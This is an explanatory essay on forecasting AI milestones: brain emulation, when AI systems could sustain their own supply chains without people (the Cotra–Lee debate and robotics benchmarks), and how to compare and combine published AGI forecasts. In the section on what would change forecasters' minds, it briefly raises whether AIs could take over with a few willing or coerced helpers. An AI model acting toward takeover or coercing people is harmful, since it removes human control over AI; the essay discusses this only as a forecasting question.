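For the inference step, AI could design the experiments, run automated laboratories and learn the relation between structure and behaviour from the results. Living tissue limits the speed of some of this work. A study of how synapses change over a week takes a week even with AI, although a laboratory can run thousands of these studies at once. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest number of AI systems capable of this research would greatly enlarge the field.

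Estimates for emulation therefore depend partly on estimates for AI. Caviola and Saad's respondents mostly expected emulations after AGI, if at all, and some thought AI would bring them sooner. A forecaster who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 should expect emulation much earlier than 2064, while one who expects them in 2060 has little reason to move the date forward. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, sets a twenty-year goal of building a working digital twin of the human brain, by about 2046. This is a target for a coordinated programme, and the roadmap gives no probability of reaching it.

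To get a probability, a forecaster can estimate each step and combine them. Suppose the chances of having the technology by 2060 are 80% for scanning, 90% for tracing, 50% for inferring how cells behave and 95% for running the model. If the steps were independent, the chance of having all four would be

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 34%

The steps are not independent, because the same money and the same AI would advance all of them. The combined chance could therefore be higher than 34%, but not above 50%, the chance of the least likely step. Estimating a date for a *conscious* emulation also requires multiplying by the chance that a brain simulation can have experiences. At the survey's median of 88%, the range of 34–50% becomes 30–44%, so this forecaster's median date falls after 2060 even if all the steps succeed or fail together.

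## Estimating when machines could do without people

A copied brain, like any other machine mind, would run on chips that use electricity and eventually fail. To outlive people, machines would have to keep the supply chain behind those chips running, from quartz mines to power stations. Intelligence would help them plan the work, but they would also need spare parts and robots on site.

AI systems would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. In Cotra and Lee's discussion of self-sufficient AI, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving their equipment and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

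Machines may do most of an industry's work and still produce nothing without people, as tractors and harvesters would on a farm if nobody could operate them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls an industry's machines "adequate" once they can produce anything at all without people, however slowly. They reach "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as it already would in chess. Self-sufficiency requires adequate machines throughout the industries that make and power AI, and those machines must replace chips at least as fast as the old ones fail. Cotra expects self-sufficiency well before supremacy, so forecasts of when machines will outdo workers in every occupation, such as the survey date of 2116, concern a harder milestone than self-sufficiency.

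### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She thought that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, the AIs could probably carry on for centuries.

Lee gives less than a 10% chance that this will happen within 20 years. His median is 50 years, or about 2076, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never will. Cotra therefore assigns a chance of more than 50% to a period for which Lee must give less than 10%. They were discussing the same definition, so differences in wording can't explain much of the gap between their estimates.

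### Brains and bodies

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra and Lee agree that these robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra leans towards blaming their software. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful without new hardware.

Lee thinks robot bodies fall short as well. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely, whereas robots still struggle to pick things up without crushing them. A robot also has to be cheap, efficient and durable. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

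The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from tests that change the AI while the robots and tasks stay the same. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports one such test, Ember-0, in which the robotics company XDOF has two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time and spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

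Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds a similar speed-up across several benchmarks. Playground compares robot-control systems with π0, the best system in its index in October 2024. The leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. But on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model fully completes only one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

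If the pace since September lasts another year, Playground projects that the leader will complete nine in ten of those tasks, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter. The faster projection is based on only three months. The projected savings come entirely from failing less often, because robot time would be no cheaper. The computing costs $230 an hour at $115 for 30 minutes, and $240 an hour at $12 for 3 minutes.

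Speed is another obstacle. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, and that it was too large to run on board a robot. Roboticists disagree about whether such models will replace specialised ones, but Astra's ability to choose exact gripper positions surprised many of them.

Artificial Analysis's test with a simulated humanoid shows how uneven these abilities are. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at four of the tasks: walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. In the other six tasks, which include watering plants and carrying a box to a shelf, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts.

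### What 96% means on a production line

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial of the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. One model kept track of the job while another controlled the arms and hands. Google reported a 96% success rate, but not the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

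Whether 96% is good enough depends on what happens after a failure. A robot that does the task 12 times an hour would fail about once every two hours. If a worker could fix each failure in two minutes, one worker could look after dozens of robots, which might suit a car company very well. Without the worker, a robot that couldn't correct its own mistakes would stop after about two hours. If it could try again with the same chance of success, it would fail twice in a row only 0.16% of the time. A robot's ability to recover from errors may therefore matter more for self-sufficiency than how often it makes them.

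智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model's success rate in laboratory tests rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. A population of machines would depend on fiddlier work than sorting brackets. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the July 2026 predecessor, with five-fingered hands, unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. If the two steps were independent, it would change a bulb about a third of the time. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledged in July that it was still working towards human-level dexterity.

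Together, these tests support Cotra's view on software, which was clearly holding robots back and has improved fast. They do much less to address Lee's objection, because none of the results shows how long a robot lasts or what it costs to repair, and simulated robots don't wear out.

### Enough robots that last

Lee thinks replacing people would take 100 million to one billion affordable, easily repaired robots, and he expects getting from a working prototype to that many to take 10 to 20 years. He distrusts short forecasts because of Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunch. Six years ago he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

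Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing. The main parts bottleneck is reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if useful robots caused a huge rise in demand at the end of 2027. They find production of 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if reducer makers expand aggressively. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The estimate assumes that people run the expansion, so robots that help build robots could speed it up.

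Output alone doesn't give the number of robots at work. Once production is steady,

robots in use = robots made per year × average working life in years

If factories built 10 million robots a year and each robot lasted ten years, the working population would be 100 million, the bottom of Lee's range. If each lasted two years, it would be 20 million. If each lasted a week, like a robot in Lee's example whose elbow motor grinds down, it would be fewer than 200,000. Making robots last five times as long therefore adds as many workers as building five times as many factories. Early signs are mixed. Black (2026) reports in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that the newest robots from Agility Robotics charge faster and work longer between charges, but cost too much for wide adoption.

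The roboticist Rodney Brooks supports Lee's caution with history. Technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electrification and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. This history is a weaker guide to self-sufficiency, because the machines would have to automate only what they need for themselves, though that could still be a large part of the economy. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, found it hard to separate chips and energy from everything that supplies them. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people.

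### Whether anyone would pay for full independence

Cotra suggests two ways AIs could learn what skilled workers know but haven't written down. First, she expects companies to automate chip production because AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, which would make it profitable to train AI on these workers' knowledge. Second, more capable AIs could read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. But that would take time, and they would have to succeed before the existing chips and spare parts ran out.

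Collier pointed out that the profit motive is weaker further up the supply chain. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots will do the jobs there, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time through very broad training.

Lee doubts that companies would pay to automate the last few tasks, arguing that it is usually cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and hire someone to bring it parts. Companies would then automate 95–99% of a job, keep a person for the rest and expand the whole system. The remaining workers would be scattered, because some have to be at a mine in Chile and others have to crawl under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to support millions of robots, and Lee thought it would take many more.

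Lee's argument is strong for an ordinary business. A plant that cuts its staff from 1,000 to 10 has already saved almost all the wages it can, so its owner has little reason to design a robot for the last ten jobs unless population decline makes workers hard to find. But self-sufficiency requires only that robots could take over if those ten people died, even if the owner never dismisses them. General-purpose robots bought for other work might be able to take over, while arms bolted to the floor could not, so the kind of robot that companies buy may matter more than how many workers they keep.

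A government that wanted successors as insurance against extinction, as Lavazza and Vilaça propose, would have a reason to pay to automate the last ten jobs even if doing so made no profit.

### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra leaves open whether humanoids will come first. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct laboratory research by people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that these machines would eventually be something like bacteria and could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. They might not need quartz mines or chip factories.

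Lee thinks that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way to do without people, but that it might take decades. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some respects, but not one that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. The human body may be similarly hard to match, since a human finger, unlike a steel one, heals itself when cut.

Forecasters have no measured trend to extrapolate to self-copying machines, so they have to judge their probability directly. Cotra says only that it is hard to keep that probability very low. Her ten-year estimate may include some chance of this route, and evidence about robot hands does little to change that chance.

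### What would change their minds

Over the next two to three years, Cotra and Lee would watch many of the same things. Cotra wants to see how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoids factories make. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer, but so far it has advanced instead. Lee cares most about the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. A rapid rise in their numbers would persuade him that self-sufficiency could come fairly soon, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them.

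If specialised robots took over more and more of the chip industry while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role.

Cotra would like someone to count how many people in the supply chain could die today without affecting the AIs. Repeating the count every year would test both forecasts more directly than any robot benchmark. It would also show when the AIs still needed only thousands or hundreds of people. Cotra considers this important for judging whether AIs could take over with a few willing or coerced helpers.

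### Calculating a date from a chain of requirements

A population becomes self-sufficient only when it has met its last requirement. If T₁ to T₄ are the years in which it meets four requirements, the date for the whole chain is the latest of them:

T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

As with the steps towards brain emulation, the separate chances multiply if the requirements are independent. These illustrative figures apply to the robot route:

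| Requirement | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2045 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that can run the supply chain | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Robots that can do the physical work | 50% | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Enough durable robots in place | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| The practical knowledge | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| All four, if independent | 3% | 19% | 40% | 58% |

Each of the four requirements has a median date of 2040 or earlier, but the median date for meeting all four is about 2048. An estimator who used only the median for the slowest requirement would be about eight years too early.

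Treating the requirements as independent is cautious, because better AI would help with the other three. If the requirements were as closely linked as possible, the median would be 2040, the same as for the slowest requirement alone. Realistic links put the median between 2040 and 2048.

A second route moves the date earlier, because only one has to succeed. Suppose self-copying machines have a separate 10% chance of making AI self-sufficient by 2045. The chance that at least one route has worked by then is

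1 − (1 − 0.40) × (1 − 0.10) = 46%

Adding a second route with a 15% chance of success by 2050 moves the combined median from 2048 to about 2046. This slightly overstates the shift, since both routes fail if AI doesn't become capable enough.

The calculation also assumes that work on all the requirements proceeds at the same time. Suppose capable AI takes 5 years, good robot bodies 8, and mass production and installation 10. All three would be finished in 10 years if they started now, but in 23 years if each had to wait for the one before.

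Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about when scaling up can start. Cotra bases her date partly on companies automating software and physical work in parallel. Lee starts his 10 to 20 years of scaling up only once a good prototype exists, so a prototype in 2036 would mean self-sufficiency in 2046–2056 at the earliest. Humanoid production is already growing before the robots are much use, so some of the work does overlap. But investors may not pay for tens of millions of robots until they have seen one that works.

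## Comparing and combining published estimates

Cotra and Lee could compare their dates directly because they had agreed on the event first. Published estimates seldom match that well, and nobody can tell how far the forecasters disagree without allowing for the differences. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. From the original publication, write down the event, when people answered, who they were and what they assumed.
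2. Restate every estimate as probabilities for the same calendar years.
3. Report the probability of "never" separately from the dates.
4. Compare the curves at several years as well as at 50%.
5. Combine estimates only if they describe the same event on the same assumptions.

People use the word "timelines" for very different events, so it takes care to identify which one an estimate refers to. Mowshowitz lists six: the arrival of some capability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, AI taking over AI research, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death.

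Even forecasters can be unclear about what their estimates assume. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did allow for this, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. They then decided to assume the fastest feasible pace, so a difference between their April and August dates may reflect the new assumption rather than a change in their views.

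A published estimate can be either a model's output or the forecaster's own view. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

### Restating estimates for the same years

In 2022 Samotsvety Forecasting, a team with a strong competitive record, gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In January 2026 eight of its forecasters gave a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. The 20-year probability can't be compared directly with the later median, but the estimated chance of AGI by 2042 rose from 32% to just over 50% between the two forecasts.

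Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, written for the technology research firm AIMultiple, reports both forecasts and adds that the old figure for 2100, 73%, is also lower than the current projection. That is less certain, because the new forecast has no figure for 2100 and a reader has to interpolate between 2041 and 2164. Linear interpolation gives 69%, but interpolating with waiting times on a logarithmic scale gives 79%, so the team may have become either less or more confident about 2100. Interpolating over ten years is usually safe, but over a century the choice of method can change the conclusion.

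### Separating "never" from "late"

The median answers in *Futures with Digital Minds* were a 50% chance of a digital mind by 2050 and a 73% chance that one will ever exist. Among the futures in which one does exist, the halfway point comes when the curve reaches half of 73%, or 36.5%. The curve is at 20% in 2030 and 40% in 2040, so a straight line between them reaches 36.5% in

2030 + 10 × (36.5 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) ≈ 2038

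Both dates are legitimate. A digital mind has an even chance of existing by 2050, and 2038 is the median date if one ever exists. Comparing one kind of date with the other is a mistake. For example, the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, also gave 2050 for AGI, but on the condition that it arrives before 2100. Under the same condition, the date for digital minds is 2036, when their probability reaches 32.5%, half the 65% chance by 2100.

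| | AGI (LEAP experts) | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway year if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2036 |
| Year of a 50% chance overall | 2057 | 2050 |

The two published estimates differ by 14 years, or by seven, when compared on the same basis, although both are given as 2050. The surveys asked different people, and respondents to the digital minds survey probably expect faster progress overall. Most of them expected AGI to come first, so the earlier dates for digital minds don't mean that anyone expects conscious machines before capable ones.

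"Never" can also cover several outcomes. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that digital minds are impossible in principle. That leaves roughly 17 of the 27 points for futures in which they are possible but nobody makes one, because of a catastrophe, a ban or a lack of interest, though medians of different questions don't subtract exactly. Respondents to the HLMI survey assumed no major disruption, so a comparison with it should exclude catastrophes but still count the chance that digital minds are impossible. The digital minds survey doesn't provide the numbers needed to do that.

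Dropping "never" answers from a survey can move its median from after a given date to before it. AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* lists a 2019 survey in which 45% of 32 experts expected AGI before 2060, 34% expected it later and 21% answered "never". If "never" counts as later than any date, fewer than half expected AGI before 2060. If a compiler drops those answers, the share who expected it before 2060 rises to 57% (45 of the remaining 79 percentage points).

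### The coherence test

If event A can't happen without event B, A can't be more probable than B by any date T:

P(A by T) ≤ P(B by T)

In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all white-collar tasks would arrive before 2028. Those tasks include AI research, so a forecaster who gave 65% must also give at least a 65% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by then. All of them called such a researcher likely in 2027, which is consistent with this requirement, but the published range doesn't show each forecaster's two probabilities.

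The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave inconsistent answers as a group. They dated the automation of surgeons later than HLMI, which includes everything a surgeon does, so no adjustment can make both answers correct.

Inconsistencies between different people's estimates can also be informative. According to Dilmegani, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave OpenAI a 45% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. The chance that anyone achieves it by then should be at least as high, since that includes OpenAI, but interpolating Samotsvety's forecast gives about 21%. The traders and the forecasters may disagree, or they may mean different things by AGI. The traders' figure is also seven months newer. Averaging the two numbers would hide the inconsistency and its possible causes.

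Passing the test is weak evidence. Two forecasts can be perfectly coherent and both be wrong by decades.

### Isolating the effect of a definition

Asking the same people about two events in one survey is one way to measure how much a definition matters. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did this at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for and would be able to do 60% within ten years. The median respondent also gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90% of these tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore moved the median forecast from 2043 to 2068.

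The sample mattered too. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences.

For *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked specialists at a 2009 conference on AGI when AI would pass a Turing test, pass third grade, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize and surpass human ability. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the 21 participants' median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The participants disagreed about the order of the milestones, but agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others.

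Because some specialists expect Nobel-quality science before a passed Turing test and others expect the reverse, no fixed number of years can convert a date for one into a date for the other. Baum and his co-authors also asked how the dates would change if the field received $100 billion. The dates moved by only a few years, but this is not a clean measure of the effect of money, because a typing error meant that some participants read $1 billion instead.

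Researchers can also assign question wordings at random, as Grace and colleagues did with tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL). The difference they found grew with the probability asked about, so it can't be added to other forecasts as a constant. In the 2023 survey, FAOL came ten years after HLMI at a 10% chance, 69 years after at 50%, and more than 700 years after at 80%. The gap also widened in the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, from 11 years at 10% to 77 at 50%.

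A third design asks directly which event will come first. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median chance that a digital mind would precede AGI was 27.5%. The answer contains no number of years, but it does set a limit on AGI forecasts. In every future with a digital mind by 2050, either the digital mind came before AGI or AGI had already arrived. So

P(AGI by 2050) ≥ 50% − 27.5% = 22.5%

A respondent who held all the median views would have to give AGI at least that chance. LEAP's overall figure of 40% by 2050 is well above that minimum.

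The AI Futures Project's forecasters each estimate when two thresholds will be reached, an Automated Coder and AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the second threshold was about one year later than his median for the first, and Lifland's was about three years later. By April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their estimates for both thresholds about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between them hardly changed.

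One to three years is much shorter than the 25 years in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey or the 69 in Grace and colleagues'. Muehlhauser suggests a reason in his review for Open Philanthropy: a machine that has just become good enough at its last remaining occupation will probably be vastly superhuman at many others, so AI might "woosh" past most definitions of human level. The choice of definition matters little if forecasters expect fast progress at that stage, but it can change their dates by decades if they expect slow progress. Any conversion between definitions should therefore come from the same forecasters as the date being converted.

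### LEAP's 2050 and the AI Futures Project's 2027

These two figures both come from 2026 but are 23 years apart. To compare them, we first need to know which 2027 forecast is meant. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the most likely year, not the median. In November 2026 the same group made a different forecast, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027.

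LEAP's definition of AGI covers all mainly non-physical occupations, so its closest match is the AI Futures Project's threshold for white-collar work. A 35–65% chance of reaching that threshold before 2028 puts the median date at roughly the beginning of 2028. LEAP's unconditional median is 2057. Comparing these similar definitions widens the gap to 29 years.

Some of the gap comes from how the event is defined. LEAP's AGI must be on sale, affordable and recognised by most of the panel. Suppose it takes five years for an AI to be released, become affordable and win that recognition. This assumption favours the view that definitions explain the gap, because it ignores a way in which the AI Futures Project's threshold is harder. Its AI has to beat top experts, which LEAP's doesn't.

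The AI Futures Project, unlike LEAP, also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a halt that lasts for decades, a forecaster's overall chance reaches 50% when the no-halt curve reaches about 71% (50% ÷ 0.7). On the forecasters' August curves for the Automated Coder, that moves Kokotajlo's median from November 2027 to about November 2028, and Lifland's from January 2030 to about 2040. (Both later dates are interpolated on a logarithmic scale of waiting time.) Lifland's median moves further because his curve has a much longer tail.

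The two forecasts were made six months apart, with news arriving in between. LEAP's survey closed on 11 May. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, and an AI that replaces researchers is unlikely to come before one that replaces programmers. Both now expect the researcher in 2027, so Kokotajlo's forecast has moved about a year earlier and Lifland's at least two. LEAP's panellists might change their forecasts less, since 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer when asked again about AI's importance.

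| Part of the 29-year gap | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Release, price and agreement | 5 years | A guess |
| Possible halts | 1–10 years | A 30% chance of a long halt |
| News since May | 2 years | Movement of the AI Futures forecasters |
| Different people with different views | 12–21 years | The remainder |

These sizes are rough, and applying the corrections to LEAP's curve instead would change them, but the last row stays large under any reasonable choice. LEAP's figures imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. To agree with the AI Futures Project about the technology, LEAP's panel members would have to believe that AI could match every white-collar expert in 2028 and still not be on sale, affordable and widely recognised eleven years later.

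It is hard to tell how much of that remainder comes from the choice of respondents and how much from real disagreement. LEAP recruits from many fields, while the AI Futures Project is a handful of people who study fast AI progress for a living. Recruiting a different panel would change LEAP's median, but the current panel's answers are still views that its members hold. Asking each group the other's question would at least remove the guesswork about definitions.

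LEAP's other answers help show where its experts disagree with the AI Futures Project. The median expert expects AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks in 2030, which isn't far from the Project's own outlook. But the experts' forecasts put AGI 27 years after that milestone, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland left one to three years between automated coding and AI that matches human experts at everything cognitive. Eight-hour tasks are a much lower bar than replacing a company's programmers, but that can't account for a difference of about 25 years.

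The estimates from Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project are easier to compare. They wrote eight days apart about the same evidence and the same event, a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. One put the probability above 50% and the other put it below. Both follow the subject closely and still disagreed, though by much less than LEAP and the AI Futures Project do.

### Collections of predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected published predictions and reduced each to a single year. If a prediction was a range, they took its midpoint. If it concerned AI somewhat below or above human level, they used the date unchanged. These rules make it possible to count hundreds of loose remarks, but they discard most of the information a comparison needs, including how sure each person was and exactly what they expected.

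Such collections also have a selection problem. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* plots one set of public predictions with a median of about 2040, similar to surveys of the time. Its writer expects public statements to favor early dates, because people who think little will happen soon rarely write books saying so. The match with the surveys is therefore less reassuring than it seems. The bias may be small, or older and gloomier predictions may happen to cancel it.

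Epoch AI's 2023 literature review usefully separated forecasts based on models from forecasts based on judgement. The two kinds fail in different ways, since a model can have one bad input and a judgement can have no explicit inputs. But they aren't independent. Cotra's 2022 judgement that transformative AI would probably arrive by about 2040 was an update of Cotra's own 2020 calculation, so pooling the two forecasts counts one researcher's view twice.

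A review can also count estimates twice by pooling a survey with the sources its respondents used. One participant in *Futures with Digital Minds* cited an earlier AI Impacts survey as a basis for their dates. Another took a figure of 0.1% for 2030 from a paper that gave it as a deliberately low bound.

### AIMultiple's 8,590 predictions

AIMultiple's collection of predictions is probably the most widely quoted, and it has faults common to other collections. Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* summarised 8,590 predictions in May 2025 and found that most surveys indicated a 50% probability of AGI "between 2040 and 2061".

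The total is the sum of 5,288 survey participants, 3,290 participants in four questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 12 prominent individuals. The Metaculus figure adds together the participants in each question, so a person who answered all four is counted four times. The same researcher may also appear in several of the AI Impacts surveys.

Participant counts for individual surveys also need checking. Dilmegani gives 550 participants for Müller and Bostrom's survey, but that is roughly the number invited. Only 170 answered, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Dilmegani's list of ten surveys also includes one whose respondents weren't asked for a date and a Microsoft report on GPT-4 that isn't a survey.

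The collection also mixes forecasts of different events, including passing a Turing test, doing 99% of paid tasks, outperforming the median worker at 90% of relevant tasks, and meeting the strict definition of HLMI. From Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, Dilmegani lists only the date for 99% of tasks, 2068, although the survey's date for 90% of tasks is 25 years earlier.

The range of 2040–2061 is a range of medians from different surveys. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* mistook it for an average and for an interval with a 50% chance of containing the date, reporting that "an averaging of the data" gave a 50% probability of human-level AI at some point between 2040 and 2061. In the 2023 survey, the cumulative probability of HLMI rises from about 37% in 2040 to about 57% in 2061, so only around 20% of the probability lies between those years, and more than a third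 comes earlier.

Grace and colleagues gave 2047 as the date for a 50% chance, but Dilmegani's 2025 edition miscopied it as 2040 and omitted the probability. Live Science then reported that the survey suggested AGI "by 2040 at the latest", turning an even chance into a deadline seven years earlier. By November 2026 Dilmegani had corrected the date, so the summary range began at 2047 instead of 2040. A reader comparing the two editions might mistake this correction for a sign that researchers had become more cautious.

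Old figures stay in such lists for years. The November 2026 edition still includes the 21 people from 2009. It lists 2045 for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, though the 2025 edition recorded that he had moved his prediction to 2032. It also lists 2040 for Patrick Winston, who died in 2019. An old figure can differ from a person's later view by several years. The 2025 edition listed 2035 for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but in early 2026 he gave about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029.

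The edition's headline answer is "late 2020s to early 2030s", but the survey range given below it is 2047–2061. The headline is much closer to what entrepreneurs and prediction markets expect. Because the title mentions 10,000 predictions, readers may mistake the headline answer for the view of thousands of researchers.

### Ranges without a midpoint

The World Economic Forum (2018) published researchers' answers to when human-level AI would arrive. Kenneth Stanley, then at Uber, said "between 20 and 2,000 years". The arithmetic midpoint of that range is 1,010 years and the geometric mean is 200, but Stanley predicted neither. Pavel Kordik's answer, "five years or later", has no midpoint, and a compiler who enters it as five years treats the earliest possible date as the expected one.

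Ben Goertzel jokingly gave 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, as the date for AGI, saying he would delay it until then to have a great party. His answer would look like the most precise forecast of the group if it were entered in a spreadsheet without that explanation.

The same problem affects medians. An AI Impacts table of surveys going back to 1972 lists the median of a 2006 conference poll as more than 50 years, with 2056 in brackets, so the actual median is some unknown date after 2056. If a compiler drops the "more than", the entry becomes a forecast for 2056, and averaging it with other surveys makes the result too early. A compiler can safely write "after 2056" and take a median across surveys, since finding a median requires only the order of the entries. If the middle entry is open-ended, the summary must be too.

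### What can be combined

Very few published estimates describe the same event on the same assumptions, but the three August forecasts of the Automated Coder do. Lifland gave it a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo a little under 90%, for an average of about two-thirds. The three forecasters share a model and discuss their views with each other, so the average deserves only slightly more trust than any one of the forecasts.

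The HLMI and FAOL results are a borderline case for combining. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* sensibly gives the two separate dates before the merged one. Most other estimates belong side by side in a table. In the table below, ≈ marks a figure interpolated from published points, logarithmically for the Automated Coder and linearly elsewhere. LEAP's probabilities take into account the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI before 2100.

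| Event | Who, when and on what assumption | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | Published 50% date | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | AI researchers, October 2023; no major disruption (Grace and colleagues) | ≈18% | ≈37% | ≈51% | 2047 | Excluded by the fitted curves |
| FAOL (every occupation) | AI researchers, October 2023; disruption not excluded (Grace and colleagues) | Under 10% | ≈12% | ≈19% | 2116 | Excluded by the fitted curves |
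| Digital mind with human-like welfare capacity | 67 experts, early 2025; catastrophes included (*Futures with Digital Minds*) | 20% | 40% | 50% | 2050 | 27% |
| AGI in non-physical work, by majority agreement | LEAP experts, April–May 2026; slowdowns not excluded (Forecasting Research Institute) | Under 20% | ≈22% | 40% | 2050, if before 2100 | 20% not before 2100 |
| AGI, definition not given | Samotsvety, January 2026; assumptions not given (Dilmegani) | ≈21% | ≈47% | ≈53% | 2041 | Not given |
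| Automated Coder | Three forecasters, August 2026; fastest feasible pace (Lifland and colleagues) | 50–90% | ≈70% or more | ≈80% or more | November 2027 to January 2030 | Not given |
| AI better than top experts at white-collar work | AI Futures Project, November 2026; no substantial slowdown (Lifland and colleagues) | At least 35–65% | At least 35–65% | At least 35–65% | About 2028, from 35–65% before that year | Not given |
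| Self-sufficient AI | Cotra, January 2026 | Not given | Over 50% | Over 50% | Before 2036 | Not given |
| Self-sufficient AI | Lee, 2026 | Under 10% | Under 10% | Not given | About 2076 | 10–20% |

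## Checking estimates against what has happened

Nobody will know for ninety years whether 2116 was a good forecast for the automation of every job. But people who forecast human-level AI also make smaller predictions, such as when a robot will fold laundry, how AI will score on a test, or how much AI companies will earn. Some of these predictions can now be compared with what happened, which shows how well forecasters judge AI's progress over a few years.

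### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". He expressed no doubt, and he was wrong, since the machines of 1985 could do very little of people's work. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of predictions, records that the mathematician I. J. Good, also in 1965, expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Good said only that this was more probable than not, so the machine's failure to appear counts less against him.

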